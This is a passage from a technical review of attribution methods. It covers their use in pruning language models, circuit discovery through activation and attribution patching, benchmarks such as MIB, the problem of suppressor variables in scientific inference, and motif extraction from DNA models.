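CAP was ahead in nine of the 12 comparisons at 10% and 20%, but most differences were small. The results also look noisy. With Wanda, Llama-3's GSM8K score rose from 59.5% to 72.1% when the researchers removed twice as many weights, and Mistral's ARC score was higher at 50% than at 10%. They used one random seed and gave no confidence intervals, so the large advantage on ARC needs to be replicated. At 50%, CAP largely destroyed Llama-3's general ability to predict text, which Sheth and colleagues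 blame on the crude scores for the feed-forward layers.

They also tried scoring the heads on Wikipedia text instead of reasoning problems. The pruned models predicted text about equally well but tended to do worse on mathematics and science. They give no figures for this observation, but it agrees with the principle that the reference examples should resemble the model's intended tasks.

### Why the answer is the wrong thing to score

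After choosing reasoning problems as examples, we still have to choose which tokens to score. Mishra (2026) tested this choice on GSM8K in the preprint *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*. The final answer is an obvious target because users care whether it is correct.

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils remain if someone has 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 5. It writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 5 = 31", then states the answer, 31. To measure a head's importance, the program switches the head off, gives the model this whole text, and checks how well it predicts the final "31". The worked solution already contains that number, so the model only has to copy it, and a head that is essential for multiplication scores near zero. If that head is then removed, the model fails when it has to write its own solution.

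Mishra found this saturation in all four models tested, with average losses on the answer tokens between 0.00009 and 0.0036. In the smaller of the two DeepSeek models, the loss was 0.00065, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for each correct token. Without the reasoning in the text, the loss rose by 1.65 and the probability fell to about 19%. With the reasoning present, one of this model's 336 heads accounted for 97% of the total importance, leaving almost no basis for ranking the others.

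Mishra then removed heads according to either their answer-token or reasoning-token ranking and compared the accuracy of the pruned models. During scoring, Mishra replaced each removed head's output with its average. For each model, Mishra removed as many heads as it took to halve accuracy under the reasoning-token ranking.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before pruning | Advantage of scoring reasoning tokens, in points | 95% interval | Repetitions |
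|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 63.0% | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 74.0% | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 118 of 784 | 71.2% | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 118 of 784 | 91.2% | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

The effect on the two small models is large and appeared in every repetition. Half of 63% is about 31%, so a loss of 27.6 points means the answer-token ranking lost nearly all the accuracy that the other ranking preserved. The results for the 7B models are inconclusive because they varied too much between repetitions. Even the better ranking is a poor way to compress these models, since removing about 12% of the heads halved accuracy. It was still far better than ranking heads by weight size, which left the small DeepSeek model with about 1% accuracy.

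Saturation cannot be the whole explanation. Mishra also scored the answer tokens with the reasoning deleted from the text, so the model had nothing to copy. That target is not saturated, but pruning with it left the small DeepSeek model 27.6 points lower and the small Qwen model 35.9 points lower than scoring the reasoning did. A likely reason is that guessing an answer straight from the question uses different heads from writing out the steps. The scoring target therefore has to cover the behaviour the pruned model must still produce and leave room for the loss to change.

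Mishra predicted in advance that the damage would be greatest where a single head dominated the scores. The data did not support this, since the 7B DeepSeek model had the most dominant head and showed no clear damage. But with only four models, two of them measured imprecisely, the question remains open.

Sheth and colleagues avoided the copying problem because their method scores text other than the model's own reasoning followed by its answer, as Mishra found when checking it. Their favourable results are therefore compatible with the failures Mishra reported.

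### How small a part can have a reliable score?

Mishra repeated the measurements on the 250,880 feed-forward neurons of the small DeepSeek model. Removing one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce. When Mishra computed the scores on two separate halves of the data, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30, and 0.78 for groups of 100.

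Adding up the scores of single neurons did not solve the problem. Removing a whole group of 100 made predictions worse in 45 of 50 groups, but the individual effects added up to an improvement in all 50. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten neurons each contribute 1.1 to an output that should be 10, and the loss is the squared error. The output is 11, so the loss is 1. Removing any one neuron gives 9.9 and lowers the loss by 0.99, so each neuron looks harmful and the ten effects add up to −9.9. Removing all ten gives an output of zero and raises the loss by 99.

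The cut-off of about 100 neurons may not apply elsewhere. Mishra measured it on one model family at low numerical precision, and higher precision might reduce the rounding errors. The neuron scores also came from a fast approximation to ablation, which failed Mishra's own accuracy check for single neurons. But higher precision and more accurate scores would not remove the interactions between neurons.

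Larger components, such as attention heads, also interact. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) report that when few components can be kept, attribution patching, a fast approximation to ablation, removes attention heads that work together. They use it only for a first selection, then choose among the remaining components with a slower method that learns which connections to keep. Rescoring after each small removal, as Yeom and colleagues do, also helps, because a filter's score can rise once its substitute is gone.

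Attribution can score groups of neurons without showing why they matter. Mishra tried to find neurons that matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting their importance on other text. Removing the top 1% by this measure raised the loss by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by plain importance and at most 0.085 for random groups. The scores clearly identified important neurons, but the subtraction made the selection worse. The method for reducing toxicity uses a similar subtraction, so it needs its own test of whether the weights it removes matter mainly for toxic text.

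### What a good result can hide

Researchers often judge a pruned language model by perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a given text. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a single wrong token that ruins a mathematical solution. If the probability of a crucial digit falls from 90% to 10% in a solution of 100 tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.022 and perplexity by about 2%, but the model will probably get the answer wrong.

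For this reason, Mishra recommends measuring accuracy, but the evidence is weaker than the preprint's summary suggests. According to the summary, perplexity barely changed, but on the small DeepSeek model the answer-token ranking raised the loss on the reasoning by 3.18 more than the other ranking did, which makes perplexity about 24 times as high. Only on the 7B Qwen model did one ranking have better perplexity and the other better accuracy, and the difference in accuracy there was uncertain. Sheth and colleagues also found that, at 20%, Llama-3 had slightly worse perplexity with CAP than with Wanda (9.57 compared with 8.70) but scored 27 points higher on ARC.

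Accuracy can miss changes as well. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and tested explanations of the pruned models on eight datasets. They removed the layers that changed their input least and did not use attribution to choose them. They ranked the input tokens with LIME and SHAP and measured comprehensiveness, the average fall in the model's confidence when the highest-ranked tokens are deleted. The table shows the results for Llama-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

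| Attention layers removed | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.821 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.807 |
| Comprehensiveness of LIME | 0.384 | 0.088 | 0.342 | 0.373 |

Removing one layer left accuracy almost unchanged but cut comprehensiveness by more than three quarters. Comprehensiveness had mostly recovered once four layers were removed. Tropeano and colleagues found similar instability elsewhere and conclude that pruning can make explanations less faithful. Lower comprehensiveness could also mean that the model has become less confident or relies on more words, as they partly acknowledge. Either way, an engineer who has checked the original model's explanations cannot assume that the check still holds after pruning, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

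## Can attributions locate the parts of a language model that perform a task?

Pruning a model tests attribution scores as a group, by measuring the accuracy of what remains. Researchers looking for the parts of a language model that perform a task can also test the scores individually, by changing one component and measuring the effect on the output. They call the components that perform a task, and the connections between them, a circuit.

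### Activation patching

A common test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The scoring target is usually the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The researcher also needs a second prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. Activation patching then works as follows:

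1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the target.
2. Run it on the second prompt and store every component's activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one.
4. Record the change in the target, then repeat step 3 for the next component.

If L is the target, the effect of component n is

c(n) = L(original prompt, with n's activation from the second prompt) − L(original prompt)

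averaged over many pairs of prompts. If the target is normally 4 and falls to 1 when an attention head receives its activation from the second prompt, the head's effect is −3. This is a form of ablation, with a replacement value that the model produced itself on a realistic sentence.

The drawback is the amount of computation. A model with 10,000 components needs 10,002 forward passes for each pair of prompts, or about a million for 100 pairs.

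### A faster approximation

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the second. A first-order Taylor expansion around a gives

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

so the estimated effect is (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a. One backward pass provides the derivative for every component, so the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass however many components there are. If a backward pass costs as much as two forward passes, attribution patching is about 2,500 times cheaper for the model with 10,000 components.

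Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that this is gradient×input under a new name. The second prompt supplies the baseline.

The approximation can miss an effect completely. Suppose the target is L(a) = min(a, 1), where a is one activation, so raising a above 1 doesn't change the target. The activation is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the second. Patching lowers the target from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the slope at a = 4 is zero, so attribution patching gives a score of zero.

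Attention behaves in much the same way. If a head divides its attention between two tokens and the first token's matching score is 10 higher than the second's, the first token gets a weight of 0.99995, and the slope of that weight with respect to the gap in scores is only 0.000045. Patching the gap to −10 changes the weight by −0.9999, but the approximation predicts a change of −0.0009.

The approximation can also overestimate an effect. The earlier function g(x) = 3x − 2x² has a slope of 3 at x = 0, so the approximation predicts that moving x to 1 will raise the output by 3. The output actually rises by only 1, because the slope falls as x increases. Small errors also matter more when effects cancel. If a component changes the target by +5 through one later head and by −4 through another, its true effect is 1. Underestimating the effect through the first head by 20% reduces the estimated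 total to zero.

### Early success with a poor approximation

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. They ranked the edges by the absolute value of their scores, kept the top ones, and compared the result with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out for three tasks. Their method recovered the circuit best on two of the tasks. On the third, ACDC did better. ACDC, which Conmy had helped develop, is a slower procedure that removes edges one by one using activation patching.

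Yet the scores approximated the effects poorly. On the task of completing Python documentation, attribution patching explained only 27% of the variance in the activation patching results and overestimated effects by about a factor of two. For the edges with the largest errors, the target followed a curve like that of g. A ranking can still be useful despite such errors if the important edges end up near the top. The reference circuits are also imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so matching them well is weaker evidence than matching measured effects well.

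They also warn against a popular target, the KL divergence between the patched and original output distributions. It is zero before any patching and can't be negative, so the original run is at its minimum. Every derivative is zero there, which makes every score zero whatever the components do.

### Three repairs

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where attribution patching overlooks important components. They found two kinds of failure and modified the method to correct both, naming the new version AtP\*. They report that attribution patching already clearly outperformed the other fast methods they tried, and that AtP\* improved on it significantly. They also provide a way to bound the probability that AtP\* has still missed an important component, which is useful to anyone who plans to ignore the low-scoring ones.

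*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) replaces the single slope with an average, as integrated gradients does. Its method, EAP-IG, computes the gradient at several points between an edge's two activations. In the example with min(a, 1), the average slope between 4 and 0 is ¼, and −4 × ¼ gives the correct effect of −1. Using too few points can still miss the effect. With three evenly spaced points (4, 2.67 and 1.33), every gradient is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Five points (4, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8) give −0.8.

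The paper reports that its method finds more faithful circuits than plain attribution patching does. It also shows that overlap with a known circuit doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A circuit could contain 99 of the known circuit's 100 edges and still be unfaithful because the missing edge carries the name to the output.

The repair most relevant to Deep Taylor decomposition is relevance patching. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP:

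estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ρ

where ρ is the component's relevance divided by its activation. They hold the standard deviation in LayerNorm constant, use LRP-0 for linear layers, and treat each activation function as its input times a fixed factor. Where a model multiplies two signals, they split the relevance equally. They use no special rule for attention. The cost is the same as for attribution patching.

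They tested eight models on 100 prompt pairs for indirect object identification. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the results of activation patching. The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

| Model | Feed-forward: gradient | Feed-forward: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP |
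|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia, 70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia, 410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2, 0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
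| Qwen2, 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. This is strong evidence that propagation rules can help outside visualisation, because the correlations are with a measured effect rather than someone's judgement of a picture. The evidence is also fairly credible because the team includes Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching in 2022. The gains are smallest for attention, where RelP has no rule of its own. On Qwen2 7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations are at most 0.63. All the results come from one task with short template sentences.

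The rules are limited by having their own reference point, which may differ from the second prompt. In the example, the rule for activation functions writes min(a, 1) at a = 4 as a × ¼ and holds the ¼ constant. This gives the correct output if the second prompt sets a to 0, but if it sets a to 2, the rule gives ½ instead of 1.

| Activation on the second prompt | True effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | RelP |
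|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Here RelP implicitly compares an activation with an absent one, as LRP-0 does, while the intervention compares two activations that are both present. Integrated gradients follows the path to the second activation, so it gets both cases right.

High correlations within each type of component can also hide errors of scale between types. Suppose three attention heads have true effects of 1, 2 and 3, and so do three feed-forward layers. If a method scores the heads correctly but gives the feed-forward layers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation within each type is perfect, but a combined ranking puts every feed-forward layer below every attention head.

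### A benchmark for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, set up a common test that does require a combined ranking. It covers four tasks and five models. The tester keeps the highest-ranked components, overwrites all the others with activations from the second prompt, and calculates

faithfulness = (L_circuit − L_none) / (L_full − L_none)

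where L_none is the target when the tester overwrites everything and L_full is the target for the intact model. The final score, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the components to all of them. A random ranking gets about 0.25.

Arora and colleagues compared many methods on 12 combinations of task and model. The table shows their averages on the validation data, with attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as components. They also propose a metric called compactness, which measures how often the circuit still scores the right answer above the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight.

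| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| RelP without an attention rule | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| RelP with constant attention weights | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Activation patching | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Learned mask (Node Pruning) | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Learned mask (DBM) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
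| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Gradient×input also does badly here. Arora and colleagues traced the disagreements between weak and strong methods mainly to the feed-forward layers, where RelP's developers had also found the largest errors. AttnLRP matches integrated gradients on CPR with a tenth as many backward passes per example.

RelP, however, does much worse than it did in its developers' test. On indirect object identification, it scored 1.41 on GPT-2, close to activation patching at 1.55, but only 0.25 on Qwen2.5 0.5B, no better than a random ranking. The difference in models and errors of scale between heads and feed-forward layers may each explain part of this.

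Two of the comparisons show which parts of the theory matter. RelP without an attention rule differs from AttnLRP mainly in the products inside attention, where AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the factors. The equal split raises CPR from 0.85 to 1.32, so avoiding the double counting in a product helps, even though the split has the inconsistencies that You and colleagues described. Conservation by itself was not enough. When Arora and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's softmax rule, which loses relevance, with one that conserves it, CPR fell to 0.56. Their rule divides by the matching score, which can be close to zero, so a different conserving rule might do better.

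AtP\* gained almost nothing over ordinary attribution patching in this comparison. Their results differed by at most 0.03 on all eight combinations where both ran, although AtP\* needed many more backward passes. This doesn't contradict Kramár and colleagues, who measured how well AtP\* finds components with large individual effects.

### Learning the ranking

Methods that learn masks search directly for a set of components that can do the task without the rest, rather than estimating each component's effect. Most train one mask for a chosen circuit size, but Matryoshka attribution trains a single ranking for all sizes.

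Each component H has a score s_H, initially zero. At every training step the program picks a random circuit size k and computes a weight for each component:

α_H = σ(s_H + c), with c chosen so that the weights add up to k

where σ is the sigmoid function. Each component then outputs a mixture, α_H times its own activation plus (1 − α_H) times its activation from the second prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. A larger circuit therefore includes more of every component, and the order stays the same.

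After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are a weighted form of integrated gradients, up to a constant shift and scale. Further training lets the ranking take interactions into account. Arora and colleagues also note that their method is neither complete nor linear, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to it, and that it optimises the end task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

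The high CPR needs careful interpretation because faithfulness has no upper limit. Suppose the target metric is 4 for the full model and −4 when the tester overwrites everything. A circuit that leaves out the heads that push the model away from the right answer might reach 8, for a faithfulness of 12/8 = 1.5. Such a circuit is better at the task than the model, so it does not describe the model's behaviour accurately. The effect is extreme for edges, where Matryoshka attribution averaged a CPR of 6.59 on the validation data and integrated gradients averaged 1.56. Integrated gradients scored higher on compactness, at about 0.93 compared with 0.83. The learned ranking is very good at finding connections that push the model towards the answer, but those connections are only part of what the model does.

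On components, it beats ten-step integrated gradients on compactness by just 0.01, so an engineer who wants a small working circuit loses little by using the simpler method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports particularly good results from combining different methods' rankings in ensembles and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

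### Features instead of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers attribute outputs to learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used such features to study subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Their method, RelP, found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using much less computation.

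Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, work with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write directly to several later layers. They score a feature by the change in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by what it writes to each later layer and by the gradient there, and add up the results:

S = Σₛ Δa · Wₛ · ∂L/∂hₛ

This is attribution patching for features. The researchers compared it with an adapted version of RelP and with patching each feature separately. The table gives the KL divergence (lower is better) from the original model's output on indirect object identification when they kept the top 50 or 200 features for each prompt.

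| Method | Llama 3.2 1B: 50 features | Llama 3.2 1B: 200 features | Gemma 2 2B: 50 features | Gemma 2 2B: 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted RelP | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Gradient-based score | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Gradient-based score with synergy | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Patching each feature | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

RelP no longer has its large advantage over gradients. The transcoder replaces the feed-forward layers, where gradients had failed most badly, so the LRP rules may have less to correct. Chen and colleagues also had to adapt RelP themselves, and RelP's developers might have chosen different rules.

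Patching features one at a time is competitive when the circuit has 50 features but hardly improves with 200, because features can matter in combination. If two features each restore 0.1 of the behaviour when kept alone but 0.6 together, their individual scores miss 0.4. The synergy version tests features near the cut-off together with a few already in the circuit, and promotes those with a positive joint effect. This helps most with small circuits, but even there, 50 features recovered only 30% of Llama's preference for the right name, compared with 27% for the basic score and 15% for RelP.

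### What patching can't identify

Activation patching is a better reference than a human-made heatmap, but it does not show exactly which parts make up a mechanism. In the benchmark, both AttnLRP and ten-step integrated gradients found better circuits than activation patching, even though the gradient methods were designed to imitate it. Activation patching may also be unreliable for single neurons, because rounding errors can exceed the effect being measured.

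One reason is redundancy. Suppose two heads each supply the name "Mary" with a strength of 3, and the output uses the stronger signal. Overwriting either head alone changes nothing, but overwriting both lowers the output by 3. Patching one component at a time therefore gives both heads a score of zero, and so would a perfect approximation of patching.

The direction of the patch also matters. A researcher can start from the second prompt and restore one original activation at a time. If a task needs two components together, overwriting either one breaks it, but restoring either one alone does not repair it. Arora and colleagues also tested restoration, which averaged 0.28, about the same as a random ranking. Fully accounting for the interactions would require patching every subset of components, which is as infeasible as computing exact Shapley values.

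The choice of the second prompt also limits what patching can find. A head that detects that the sentence needs a person's name may have the same activation on both prompts, since both need one. Copying the activation then changes nothing, so the head's measured effect is zero even if the model could not do the task without it. Using an unrelated sentence as the second prompt would reveal the head, along with many others that have nothing to do with choosing between Mary and John.

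Finally, a large effect shows where the model does something relevant, but not what it does there. A head with an effect of −3 might copy the name "Mary", suppress "John", or mark which name occurs twice. Results from related tasks can narrow this down. When Arora and colleagues trained rankings for subtraction, addition and calculations with months on Llama 3.1 8B, the same two attention heads ranked highly in all three, which agrees with an earlier study of arithmetic. This suggests that the heads have a shared role in calculation, but doesn't show which step they perform.

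To test a specific claim about a component's role, a researcher has to change the quantity it supposedly represents and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a separate track for such tests. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn where a model stores a given quantity, did best on it. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, even though they produce smaller circuits.

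## Can attributions support scientific conclusions about the data?

Researchers can test a claim about a circuit by changing the language model and running it again. A scientist who trains a model to predict a disease has a harder task, because the attribution scores describe the model, but the scientist wants to learn about the disease.

A conclusion about the disease needs an accurate model, a faithful attribution, and a link between how the model uses a feature and how that feature actually relates to the disease. The feature might only vary with the disease, which is an association, or it might be a cause, so that changing it would change the disease. A fever helps a model predict an infection, but lowering the fever doesn't cure the infection. Even the weaker claim of an association can be false when the model is perfectly accurate and the attribution perfectly faithful.

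### Suppressor variables

The error comes from suppressor variables, which improve a prediction only by cancelling noise in another input. In a simple case from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the inputs are

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

where s is the signal to predict and d is unrelated noise. The best model, x₁ − x₂, gives both inputs equally large weights, although x₂ has no association with s.

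Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a good model corrects for age. Suppose that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and that the risk of disease depends on the excess:

risk score = pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age

A 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 has a risk score of 10. An average patient, aged 40 with a blood pressure of 120, has a score of 0. With the average patient as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns +20 to pressure and −10 to age. People of all ages are equally likely to have the disease in this example, but a doctor might conclude from the −10 that old age protects against it.

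Age helps the model because it becomes informative once the blood pressure is known. Among patients with a reading of 140, the younger ones are more likely to be ill, since 140 is further above normal for them. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as collider bias, an association that appears between two independent causes when we hold their common effect fixed. Here age and the disease both affect blood pressure.

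The noise in the two inputs doesn't have to be identical. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider a signal of +1 or −1 in the first input and correlated noise in both. If the noise has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the weights of the best linear classifier have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

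With c = 0.9, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large as the informative feature's. That ratio depends on the units of measurement, so it exaggerates the problem for methods that multiply the weight by the input. The suppressor's typical SHAP score is about 85% of the informative feature's, so it would rank second here. In a larger model, it could easily outrank features with a weaker signal.

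### Which methods avoid the error?

Wilming and colleagues derived the score that each method gives the suppressor when the noise is correlated.

| Method | Suppressor's score |
|---|---|
| Gradient and LIME | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | Not zero, unless the input equals its baseline |
| SHAP, with absent features drawn independently | Generally not zero |
| SHAP, with absent features drawn to fit the others | Generally not zero, and also depends on the informative feature |
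| Permutation importance (the loss in accuracy after shuffling a feature) | Not zero |
| Pattern (the covariance between a feature and the model's output) | Zero |
| FIRM (how much the average output varies with a feature) | Zero |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, with a root point estimated from the data | Zero |

The successful methods all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. In the simple example, Pattern calculates the covariance of x₂ with x₁ − x₂. This is the covariance of d with s, which is zero.

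Deep Taylor decomposition can give either answer, depending on the root point. Suppose the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, so the inputs are (5, 3) and the output is 2. Expanding around (0, 0) gives scores of 5 and −3, while expanding around (3, 3), where only the noise is present, gives 2 and 0. Both points are valid roots because the model outputs zero at each, and both sets of scores add up to 2. The propagation rule PatternAttribution finds the second root by estimating the noise from the training data. This avoids the error in linear models, but the theory gives no reason to prefer that root over the other.

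*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results from an experiment on 100 synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern in the upper left and upper right. The researchers trained linear classifiers to detect the signal, then checked whether each method gave high scores to the pixels associated with it.

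Pattern, FIRM and PatternAttribution performed almost perfectly when the signal was strong. SHAP, LRP and ordinary Deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well, while LIME and permutation importance stayed near an AUC of 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. LRP gave much less relevance to the lower left corner, which contained only signal, than to the upper right, which contained only the distractor.

Klaus-Robert Müller, who helped develop Deep Taylor decomposition, took part in the study, which makes the method's poor result more credible. Pattern's success is less surprising, because Haufe helped develop it and the benchmark defines an important pixel as one associated with the class, which is almost exactly what Pattern measures. PatternAttribution also produced maps that barely resembled the individual images they were meant to explain, so it may describe the dataset better than the individual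 prediction.

All these results concern linear models. Haufe and colleagues report that PatternGAM and PatternLocal, two extensions of Pattern, improved explanations in tests with non-linear data.

### When the criterion rejects too much

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method is suitable for scientific discovery only if every feature with a non-zero score is associated with the target. This criterion excludes suppressors, but it can also exclude real discoveries.

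Suppose two gene variants are independent and each occurs in half the population. A disease develops in people who have exactly one of them. The disease then affects half of the people with the first variant and half of those without it. The same is true of the second variant, so neither is associated with the disease on its own, although together they determine who gets it. Pattern would give both variants a score of zero.

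This case is awkward for Haufe and colleagues, because they mention unknown interactions between genes as something attribution might discover. *cc-Shapley* stresses that interactions can create information that no single variable contains, and Wilming and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Suppressors and interacting causes can both have zero association with the target, so a scientist can't tell them apart without knowing something about how the data arose.

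### Is the score wrong?

A defender of attribution can reply that the suppressor's score correctly describes the model. If a nurse types the 60-year-old's age as 80 by mistake, the risk score falls by 10, as the model's weight on age implies. An engineer looking for the cause of that error would want age to have a high score. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can help with debugging.

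They object that inputs in real data don't usually change separately. If the patient actually ages by 20 years, normal pressure rises by 10, and the two effects cancel. Haufe and colleagues go further and question whether a model "uses" a feature if its output is statistically independent of that feature.

Both descriptions are accurate. The score of −0.5 per year describes how the prediction changes when only the recorded age changes, while the zero from Pattern describes how the prediction varies with age across real patients. The distinction matters when a protected attribute such as sex has a high attribution score in a hiring model. The model may be discriminating, or it may be correcting for a bias in another input. If a test underrates women by five points, a model that adds five points for women depends on sex, but removing that dependence would make its predictions less fair.

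An auditor therefore has to find out whether the test is biased before deciding what the attribution means. A simpler model doesn't avoid this problem, since the model in the example is already linear.

### Selecting features

The same distinction affects feature selection, in which a researcher keeps only some of the inputs. The researcher can rank features by their average absolute SHAP score or, more simply, by their correlation with the target.

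In the experiment by Wilming and colleagues, correlation was better than SHAP at finding the pixels associated with the class, even though their version of SHAP accounts for correlated features. A scientist who wants a list of possible signs of a disease may therefore do better with correlation. But discarding the suppressor would be a mistake for prediction. Without age, the model in the earlier example couldn't distinguish the 60-year-old with excess pressure from a healthy 80-year-old, since both have a pressure of 140.

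| Type of feature | Correlation with the target | SHAP score | Keep for prediction? | Study as a possible sign or cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative on its own | High | High | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressor | None | Often high | Yes | No |
| One of two interacting causes | Possibly none | High | Yes | Yes |
| Copy of an informative feature | High | Shared with the original | No | Yes |

Duplicate features can distort a SHAP ranking. If three identical sensors share a total score of 6, each gets 2 and ranks below an unrelated sensor with a score of 3. A researcher who keeps only the top sensor then loses the stronger signal. SHAP can also divide the credit differently for equally good models, as with the two thermometers.

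Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that have both a high attribution and an association with the target. This removes suppressors, but it would also remove the two gene variants. If the goal is prediction, the researcher can test whether the disputed features help by training models with and without them and comparing their accuracy on new data.

### From DNA scores to motifs

Genomics provides some of the best evidence that attribution can lead to discoveries. Proteins called transcription factors control genes by binding to short patterns in DNA, known as motifs. BPNet is a neural network that predicts where these proteins bind, and the related ChromBPNet predicts how accessible each stretch of DNA is. Researchers extract motifs from such models as follows:

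1. Score every base in many sequences, usually with DeepLIFT or the closely related DeepSHAP.
2. Pick out short stretches with high scores.
3. Group similar stretches into motifs with a program called TF-MoDISco.
4. Compare the motifs with known ones, for example in the JASPAR database.

*Promoter sequence and architecture determine expression variability* used these steps on promoters, the DNA regions where gene activity starts. It reduced 18,035 high-scoring stretches from promoters with stable activity to 41 groups, and 21,942 from promoters with variable activity to 47.

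Grouping makes the result less sensitive to noisy gradients. If the random error in one score has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 independent examples reduces it to 0.1. Averaging does not remove an error that occurs in every example, however. For example, one way of measuring DNA accessibility uses an enzyme that cuts DNA where it is accessible but prefers certain sequences. Without a correction, the model's scores in *ChromBPNet* highlighted the enzyme's preferences. After *ChromBPNet* modelled that bias separately, the scores highlighted the motifs of two transcription factors instead.

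The uncorrected scores may have been faithful, and the sequences were associated with the measurements. The error was in the measurement itself, so the criterion proposed by Haufe and colleagues would not have caught it.

### Choosing a baseline for DNA

DNA has no obvious equivalent of the black image baseline. *Neural network modeling of differential binding between wild-type and mutant CTCF* uses a sequence of Ns, the symbol for an unknown base. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* uses 20 shuffled versions of each sequence, which break up the motifs but keep the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of bases.

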